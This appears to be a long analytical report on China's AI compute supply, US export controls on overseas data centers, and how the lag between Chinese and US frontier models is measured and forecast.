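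The number of chips with Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. According to SemiAnalysis, CXMT would increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only in December and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters. If CXMT expanded early in the year, Huawei could have far more than 240,000 such chips.

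About a third of the 1.5 million chips use foreign HBM, but they account for about 43 percent of the compute because the 910C is stronger than the 950. Huawei's 2026 output is therefore a poor guide to what China can produce without foreign memory. The chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly half a percent of Nvidia's output.

### Projections to 2030

For later years, Epoch AI calculates what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out stockpiles, smuggling and chips with slower memory. Huawei's output on this basis grows to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia's grows to nearly 100 million.

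The 2028 figure is only slightly above Huawei's total for 2026. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output could fall for a while, unless it smuggles more HBM or makes more chips that don't need HBM. A straight-line projection from 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026 would miss this.

The gap between the companies is the product of two ratios:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

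In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can provide to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei can get with that supply. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 times because Chinese memory makers expand quickly, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte rises to 9 times as it moves to stronger chips, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Memory would still be the larger factor in 2028, but Huawei's weaker processors would account for nearly as much of the gap.

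In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30 percent of them to HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. Some analysts expect only 1.4 million wafers a month, which would lower the range to about 8 to 13 million if nothing else changed. Epoch AI calls this calculation far rougher than its others, partly because it has to guess the specifications of a chip that Huawei hasn't described.

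Several assumptions could fail, including the assumption that Huawei will make no more chips with slower memory. Its published plans through 2029 include none, but earlier forecasts for 2026 overlooked a chip of that kind. Huawei plans to double performance with its next generation, which implies that another such chip would be about as powerful as an H100. If Huawei made another 750,000 of them in 2028, its output would be 1.75 million H100-equivalents instead of 1 million, a signed error of +0.56. Its output would then be 1.75 percent of Nvidia's instead of 1 percent, so even a large error in forecasting Huawei's output can have little effect on the estimated balance between the two countries.

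Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Other assumptions may make the projections for Huawei too high. The model assumes that SMIC can make enough working processor dies and that packaging plants can keep up. If either falls behind, the projections are upper limits. The model also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's memory will fall only from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028, even though Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others want that memory for their own chips.

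Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on processing power. Using only Chinese HBM, it would ship 1.4 percent as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. Bandwidth matters more for work that spends most of its time fetching data, such as writing long answers for users.

### Why a national total is not a laboratory's budget

No Chinese laboratory can use all of China's chips. In mid-2025 Epoch AI calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei planned to make that year could in theory perform about 10^28 operations a year. It still judged them insufficient to train a leading model, because dozens of developers would share them, many would be used to run models for users, and large Ascend clusters had run inefficiently in the past.

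These factors multiply. Suppose half of the 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 serve users, the rest train models at half of Nvidia's efficiency, and ten developers share that training capacity equally. Each developer would get the equivalent of 22,000 H100s for training. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they show how a total that seems like enough for many frontier training runs can leave each developer with barely enough for one.

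The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that China held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute and DeepSeek about 1 percent, or about a fifteenth of China's total. If that fraction stayed the same and China got 150,000 more H100-equivalents than expected, DeepSeek would get about 10,000 of them.

In that case, the signed error would be equally large for DeepSeek and for China, since both would have grown by the same proportion. In practice the shares won't stay fixed. A laboratory that trains on Nvidia chips gains little at first from a much larger supply of Ascends, whereas one that has already adapted its software to them may gain a lot. Beijing could also direct chips to a few developers, which would give China's best-equipped laboratory more compute even if the national total didn't change.

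### The H20 stop of 2025

The license requirement of April 2025 froze H20 orders from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others until the US government reversed its decision about three months later. Chinese labs kept releasing strong models in the meantime. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July, reached the top of international rankings of open-weight models.

Mint reported that slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections became common for people using the models. Within days of launching K2, Moonshot publicly acknowledged that the model was very slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed its next model because it feared similar problems.

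The H20 ban probably wasn't the only cause. K2 was larger than any comparable open-weight model, and its sudden popularity would have strained even a company with more chips. New chips also take time to install, so a three-month ban can explain only part of a shortage that appeared in July. Still, the pattern fits a loss of H20s, which are more useful for inference than for training because their memory is fast relative to their modest processing power.

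If the report is right, DeepSeek's delay means that a shortage of chips for serving users can increase the lag even when it doesn't slow training, because a finished model that the developer lacks the chips to serve does not count as a release. Publishing the parameters partly solves this problem, since companies abroad can then run the model on chips that the developer couldn't buy. According to Mint, limited access to chips is one reason so many Chinese laboratories publish their models.

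### The US rule of November 2026

A harder test began on November 19, 2026, when a new US rule on overseas data centers took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. Until then, the export controls had mainly covered the physical movement of chips, so a Chinese laboratory could often rent chips abroad that it could not import.

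The new control applies to data centers anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. To get a chip's total processing performance, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 15,832 units. The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s:

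12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is a low limit for training. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 758 chips. A frontier run on tens of thousands of chips is far above the limit.

The rule is also meant to prevent workarounds. It counts several sites together if they operate as one pooled resource, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. It also covers a non-Chinese company that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese one. If a data center begins serving Chinese customers after its chips have arrived, it may need authorization for the chips it already has.

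The combined count seems to exclude separate sites that don't pool their capacity. This could restrict training more than inference, since a developer can serve users from many small sites but cannot easily train one large model across them. The rule also exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products or videos, but not the training of general models.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. VOA gives the deadline as February 17, 2027. BIS will decide case by case, so a large share of existing rentals might continue, or almost none. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is also unclear which existing contracts qualify for the 90 days.

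The same rule requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US companies. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some preapproved companies. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries within days. The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the government announced it would not enforce it.

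A model of Chinese factories would leave out all of this. Even if Huawei met every production target for 2027, Chinese developers could lose more compute abroad than Huawei added at home.

### Reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The first reports of delays appeared a week after the rule took effect. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but hadn't, two people told Reuters. One of them partly blamed US companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

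Moonshot depends more on computing abroad. It usually puts out a major release every six months, as it did with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person who knows its operations said the company expected releases to be 12 months or more apart if it lost all overseas access, because it could not find enough capacity in China. That person thought Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027, rather than in January 2027 as the usual schedule would imply.

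Distillation is a second cause here too. Another source told Reuters that safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development and that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and other Chinese developers.

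The rule probably did not cause the delay that had already happened. Z.AI had scheduled GLM-5.5 for the month the rule took effect, and existing data centers had until February to get licenses. Distillation safeguards better explain the missed date. The sources predicted further delay from the rule.

The forecasts are also conditional. Moonshot's interval doubles only if it loses all its overseas access, which licenses or new suppliers could prevent. Moonshot was already trying to rent more computing power in Europe. The "12 months or longer" figure is therefore a worst case rather than the rule's expected effect.

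Anonymous sources can know things that public data does not reveal, such as a company's internal schedule, but they can also have interests that readers cannot check. A company that wants looser rules or more state support has a reason to describe the damage as severe, while one trying to raise money has a reason to play it down. Most of the explanations Reuters reported came from one person each. VOA repeated the delays from Reuters, so its article does not independently confirm them.

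Even an accurate report of a delay is weak evidence of how capable the model will be. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week that Reuters reported the delay, and claimed that it matched models three or four times its size. If that is true, Z.AI's progress slowed less than the flagship's delay suggests. A delayed model may also improve more on its predecessor than it would have if released on time.

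A release that slips once lengthens the developer's lag by, at most, roughly the length of the delay, because a Chinese developer's lag grows by one month for each month its best model stays the same. If K4 arrives six months late and is no better for the extra time, Moonshot's lag would be up to six months longer than without the delay. China's lag would grow by less if another Chinese laboratory released a better model in the meantime.

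The two causes should affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation hurt post-training, the later stage when developers refine a model's performance on particular tasks. This would soon slow updates to existing models. Limits on remote computing hurt pretraining, the long first stage that builds a model's basic abilities, so their effect would come later and fall mostly on flagship releases.

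Comparing companies could help separate the effects of the computing rule from those of the safeguards. Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on overseas data centers, according to Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, while other developers combine Nvidia and domestic chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind schedule in 2027 and the others do not, the computing rule is the more likely cause. If all of them slow down about equally, the safeguards are a more plausible cause, though the companies also differ in how much they distill.

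### Training on Chinese chips

The damage from the rule depends on whether developers can replace Nvidia chips with Huawei's. So far, most have avoided training on Huawei chips. According to Epoch AI, more than 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

The evidence for individual models is uneven, and only some of it comes from the developers themselves.

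| Developer | Use | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Training of V3 | Nvidia H800 | Developer's own report |
| Huawei | Training of its own language models | Several thousand Ascends per run | Developer's disclosures |
| iFLYTEK | Training of Spark 3.5 (2024) and Spark X1 (2025) | Entirely Chinese hardware | Reports from the time |
| DeepSeek | Attempted training of R2 | Ascend, then Nvidia | Secondhand account |
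| ByteDance, Tencent | Inference | Ascend, with Nvidia reserved for training | Companies' stated plans |

Huawei's and iFLYTEK's models show that training on Chinese chips is possible, but not that it works at the frontier, where training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They also don't show how much extra time and engineering the developers needed.

The best-known failure is DeepSeek's R2. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Social media users had earlier spread rumors that R2 had been trained on Ascends. Claims in either direction deserve caution until a developer describes a model's hardware in a technical report.

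Software is a large part of the difficulty. Developers complained in 2025 that CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, was unstable and poorly documented. Software can matter as much as hardware. SemiAnalysis measured almost five times as much output from the same Nvidia system with one inference program as with another.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system planned for the end of 2026 would link 8,192. At that size the chips can't all communicate at full speed, because data between distant chips passes through shared connections that may become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows training.

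Both problems could shrink as more developers use the chips. Huawei designed the Ascend 950 to run code written in the style used for Nvidia's chips, and each lab that trains on Ascends will find faults that Huawei can fix. Export controls speed this up by leaving developers fewer alternatives. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on such systems, and Moonshot planned to approach Chinese chipmakers about training.

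Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and US models to widen at first, and Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to American restrictions later. If he is right, Chinese models will depend more on Chinese chip production, and errors in chip forecasts will matter more in a few years than they do now.

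## How far behind Chinese models are, and why the measures disagree

In mid-July 2026 the best Chinese model was about six weeks or five months behind the US frontier, depending on the index. Both figures are for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. US developers had built every model that led Epoch's index, the ECI, in that time.

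Some of the disagreement comes from the tests, and a surprising amount comes from the way analysts turn scores into months.

### Measures of general capability

No single benchmark is useful for comparing models across the whole period since 2023. A test that is hard for today's models would have been far too hard for earlier ones, and today's models answer almost everything on the older tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues call it a mistake to measure all historical models with one set of benchmarks (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

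The ECI gets around this by linking the benchmarks statistically. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains the method, which comes from research on school exams, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Epoch AI estimates one capability number for each model and two numbers for each benchmark: its difficulty, meaning the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and how steeply scores rise with capability. It chooses the numbers that best predict all the known scores, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

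The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simpler version of the same method, which it describes in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The probability p that a model solves a task depends only on the model's capability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescales the results so that a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points stronger solves about 91 percent of them. The general index covers 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On this index, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

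In the spring, CAISI had found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging it about eight months behind and level with GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were less than three months old. The Decoder suspected that CAISI had a political agenda, but Epoch AI's scores support CAISI's finding. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the ECI, slightly below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

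That lag is for V4 Pro and may not represent China as a whole. CAISI considered V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model at the time, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0 on the ECI and was only five months behind at release. The error ranges of the two scores overlap, so it's unclear which model was better. Choosing one over the other therefore changes China's apparent lag by three and a half months.

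### Measures of cyber skills

Several of the most quoted lags for 2026 concern only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and as Opus 4.5 on longer exercises. GLM-5.2 came out about four months after Opus 4.6 and seven months after Opus 4.5, so AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

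The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the longer exercises, which take place in simulated networks. Long tasks may separate models more because small weaknesses compound. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step attack about 37 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 98 percent of the time, it completes the attack about 13 percent of the time.

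CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. Yet GLM-5.2 scored only 21 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, while GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. The gap was large because GLM-5.2 was near the frontier of February, and AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in cyber capability with those two US models in April 2026.

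Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives GLM-5.3, which was out by late August, a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a separate index for cyber skills. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described what is apparently the same finding as a general gap in intelligence. The finding measures only cyber skills, so it doesn't conflict with the shorter lags that other Chinese models had on the general ECI.

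In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber skills on September 17 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and argue that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". That would suggest a lag of about five months. But while both models can build complete attacks, they may not be equally good at it, so the comparison is compatible with Barry's longer lag.

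### Votes and weighted averages

The smallest gaps come from measures that don't give a lag in months. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best US model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. The 2.7 percent figure is based on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

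A percentage lead in such a rating means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the best model has 1,500 points, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, which means it wins about 56 percent of its votes against the runner-up. Adding 1,500 points to every rating would halve the percentage lead without changing any votes. Votes also can't show much of a difference on questions that both models answer well.

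Artificial Analysis combines scores from many benchmarks into an index from 0 to 100 and chooses the weights itself. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 percent of the index in July. He considers the index a fair measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general capability. A Chinese developer that concentrates on programming agents will therefore look closer to the frontier on this index than on the ECI.

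### From points to months

For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI reported two averages that seem to contradict each other. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 8 ECI points and by four months. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9

Both can be right because the frontier rises in jumps. The best US score was 150.3 on November 17, 2025, and 158.6 on March 5, 2026, four releases later. A model that scored 150.4 on March 5 would have been 8.2 points behind but only three and a half months behind, because the first US model to reach 150.4 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro on November 18.

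The same thing happened to Kimi K2.6. On April 23, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, K2.6 was 10.71 points behind, which would take about nine months at the usual rate. Its lag was 5.1 months, counted from Gemini 3 Pro. The points came from three places:

- Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's level by 2.06 points on the day it came out.
- At its usual rate, the US frontier would have gained another 5.98 points in the 5.1 months since.
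- It gained 2.67 points more than that, because progress was unusually fast.

The table applies the strict definition of lag to every model that set a new Chinese record on the ECI between January and mid-August 2026. The lags and gaps are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First US model at that level | Lag at release | Score gap that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
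| Kimi K2.5 | January 27 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months | 6.9 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 31 | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 months | 9.2 points |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 months | 7.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 7.6 points |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 months | 8.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | 5.2 points |

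In the first week of April, the Chinese record rose by only 1.5 points, but the lag fell by more than three months. GLM-5.1 had scored just high enough to pass GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, so the lag was now measured from Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. On July 15 it was 7.1 months. K3 cut it to 4.4 months the next day, but by September 1 it had risen to 5.9, with K3 still the best Chinese model that Epoch AI had scored. The daily average from January 1 to September 1 was 6.3 months, slightly below the long-run average of seven.

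Jumps don't explain all of the difference between four months and seven. The open-weight models in the table were 4.4 to 5.7 months behind at release, and they only fell further behind afterward. Epoch AI's average of four months must therefore come from a more generous way of counting or from earlier versions of the scores.

Other ways of counting are also reasonable. scaling01 gives a range for each model, from the last US model it beats to the first US model that beats it. For K3 the range is 4.4 to 5.3 months. For DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, it would be much wider, from about five weeks (counted from OpenAI's o1, which was better) to more than four months (counted from o1-mini, which was worse). scaling01 also fits a trend line to each country's record models and measures the distance between the lines, which gives 6.1 months for July 2026. The trend lines smooth out the jumps, but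 they would also hide a real change in the trend for some time.

A backward-looking lag, which measures how long ago US models reached China's current level, can also differ from the time China needs to reach the current US level. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would score about 161 on the ECI. His trend line for Chinese models reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The backward-looking lag was less than half as long. The wait is longer because his trend line is steeper for US models than for Chinese ones, and because Mythos Preview was far above the models that K3 had matched.

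### The course of 2026

Chinese models moved up the rankings from June to August. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that GLM-5.2 entered the Artificial Analysis index in fourth place. *Chinese AI startup Z.ai narrows gap with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Chen and Soni, 2026) reported that by early July it was fifth, and second in a ranking for building web pages. K3 then reached third place on Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's programming ranking. In August, Cloutier and colleagues wrote that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do much of the programming and agent work that had made Anthropic's fortune.

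Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the score gap shrank over the same months. The gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year before falling to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). China Daily put it at about 3 percent in early October, after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

In late November, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best US model, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one. Kimi's score was 28 percent lower, but that can't be compared with the 3 percent gap from less than two months earlier, which comes from a different measure. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent, while Fable 5 led GLM-5.2 by about 17 percent on Artificial Analysis. Calculated the same way as that 17 percent, the US lead in November was 38 percent.

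Part of that increase comes from a change Artificial Analysis had made to its index's method in the preceding weeks. Tom's Hardware noted that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. Harder tests can also raise the percentage lead even when the gap in points stays the same. If scores of 60 and 50 both fall by 10 points, the lead grows from 20 percent to 25 percent.

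The ECI changes between editions too. Gemini 3 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking both came out in November 2025:

| Edition of the ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 Thinking | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores to December 2025 | 153.99 | 145.05 | 8.94 |
| Scores to May 2026 | 153.45 | 145.60 | 7.85 |
| September 2026 | 153.06 | 146.11 | 6.95 |

After these two models were already on the market, new test results changed Epoch AI's estimates and shrank the gap between them by two points, or 1.7 months at the usual rate. A reader comparing an old article with a new one could mistake this revision for Chinese progress.

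An analyst needs scores for the same models under both versions to separate real movement from a change of method. Without those scores for Artificial Analysis, we don't know how much of the autumn widening is real, but some of it surely is. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 since the summer, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro appears from its name to be an update of K3.

Release dates also set an upper limit on the lag. If no Chinese model had improved on K3 by November 25, the lag on the ECI would have been 8.7 months, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro in March. Any better Chinese model would have made it shorter. Mozilla estimated a lag of three to six months in September, and Tom's Hardware later wrote that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine. Nine months is slightly above the limit, so it is better read as a warning about the future than as a measurement for November.

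### Which way the biases push

Tuning models to public benchmarks makes the lag look too short. Developers can train on published questions, sometimes without meaning to, and a model then does better on the test than on similar work. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, Hindustan Times reported. American developers can tune their models too, so tuning shortens the apparent lag only to the extent that Chinese models gain more from it.

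CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, school mathematics | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

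Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but on PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both. The secrecy of PortBench's questions may not fully explain the discrepancy, because PortBench is also harder. A test on which every model scores above 90 percent can't show much difference between them, even if none of them trained on its questions.

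Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 found none that tested cyber skills, long documents or serious mathematics. Independent evaluators avoid this bias by choosing their own tests.

Counting unreleased US models would also widen the gap, since the measured frontier includes only public models. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, though perhaps not to the final version. On that day the best Chinese model was 8.0 ECI points behind the best released US model but would have been about 12.8 points behind Mythos Preview. K3's lag in July would grow only from 4.4 months to 4.7 if counted from February 24 instead of March 5, but the lag of a Chinese model with 160 points would grow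 by about two months.

Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, so only the difference between US and Chinese release delays matters. scaling01 thinks US developers test more thoroughly for safety before release, which could add about a month to the true lag.

By contrast, CAISI's choice of model versions overstates the gap between the models the public can use. CAISI tested the US models with some safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities, and included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected users. If a US model refused a customer's cyber requests, the practical gap for that customer would be smaller than the gap in CAISI's scores.

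Capability scores leave out the cost of running a model, and the direction of the resulting bias depends on what the comparison is for. The scores make Chinese models look too weak for a user with a fixed budget. GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much as leading closed US models, and V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven CAISI tests. But the scores make China look too strong when the comparison is about how much work a whole country can do with its models. Running a benchmark takes only one copy of a model, while a company or an army may want a million copies, and US developers have far more chips to run them on. K3 is also very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 judges that it needs more computation than US models to reach an answer.

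Restricting the comparison to open-weight models can make China look further behind. Qwen3.7-Max, apparently a closed model, held the Chinese record on the ECI from May to July. GLM-5.2, released during that period, was probably the best open-weight model in the world, according to CAISI, but it scored 1.5 points lower than Qwen3.7-Max. On the day GLM-5.2 was released, its lag was 6.9 months and Qwen3.7-Max's was 6.1 months.

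### Which measure a forecast question should name

Forecast questions about general capability should use the lag on the ECI. Epoch AI publishes scores and release dates for models from both countries, so anyone can repeat the calculation. CAISI has better private tests, but it publishes assessments of particular models rather than a regularly updated ranking. The Artificial Analysis index suits questions about its own rankings, if they specify the version. Questions about cyber risk should use a cyber measure, since the lag in cyber capability can differ from the general lag by months.

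Naming the ECI is not enough, however. The question should also settle these points:

- One edition of the index supplies all the scores, so that revisions don't count as progress.
- Every publicly released model counts, whether open-weight or closed.
- The lag runs from the first US model with at least the same score.
- The answer is an average over a quarter, because a single release can cut the lag by nearly three months overnight.

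Even then the answer will be imprecise. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for K3 is 154.7 to 159.7 points. With the US scores held fixed, the lag at release is 7.1 months at the lower end of that range and 2.8 months at the upper end. Measurement error could therefore decide the answer to a question about whether the lag is above or below five months. It matters less if forecasters instead predict the number of months and are scored by how far off they are.

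A forecasting question about China's lag can have different answers depending on the measure, so it needs to name one. Suppose a question asked in early 2026 whether the best Chinese model would be less than three months behind the US frontier on July 17. The answer would be yes on the Artificial Analysis index, where scaling01 put K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind, but no on the ECI, where it was 4.4 months behind. A forecast of exactly three months would have a signed error of +0.71 against scaling01's central Artificial Analysis estimate of 1.48 months, which counts as underestimating China. Against the ECI figure, its error would be −0.38, which counts as overestimating China.

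## Why a tenfold compute deficit costs months, not years

In 2025 the US developer Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by only about seven months on average. The lag can be this short because the leader's compute grows so fast. If the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold in a year, a developer with a tenth of it today has as much as the leader had about ten months ago.

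### From a compute ratio to a lag

The formula in this section is the reference's own arithmetic rather than a published result. It needs three quantities:

- R is the leader's physical compute divided by the follower's on the same day.
- g is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows in a year.
- e is the catch-up saving, the factor by which a follower can cut the compute it needs because another developer has already built a model that good.

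Suppose both developers know the same algorithms. If the leader's effective compute today is E, the follower's is worth E × e ÷ R. The leader had that much L years ago, when its own effective compute was E ÷ g^L. Setting the two equal gives the lag in years:

L = ln(R ÷ e) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose the compute deficit is tenfold (R = 10), physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, for combined growth of fifteenfold a year (g = 15). With no catch-up saving, the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. A threefold saving (e = 3) cuts it to about 5 months. If algorithms didn't improve, g would be 5 and the lag without any saving would be about 17 months.

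Better algorithms shorten the lag even though both sides have them, because the follower uses today's algorithms to reach a level the leader reached with older ones. The lag grows with the logarithm of R, so each doubling of R adds about three months. A hundredfold deficit would produce a lag of 20 months rather than 100.

### How fast the frontier grows

The fivefold figure for physical compute comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and is the annual growth of compute in frontier training runs since 2020. Epoch AI finds slower growth in other measures. The combined power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and the record for the largest data center doubles every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year.

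Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if the leading developers take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* expects that to continue in 2026 but warns that within a few years the leaders could hold so much of the world's compute that their growth would depend on total production. If growth at the frontier slowed, the same compute deficit would mean a longer lag.

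Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3× to 4× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites published estimates for training including 3×, 6× and 16× a year. Its author guesses 10×, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The title of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a higher figure still.

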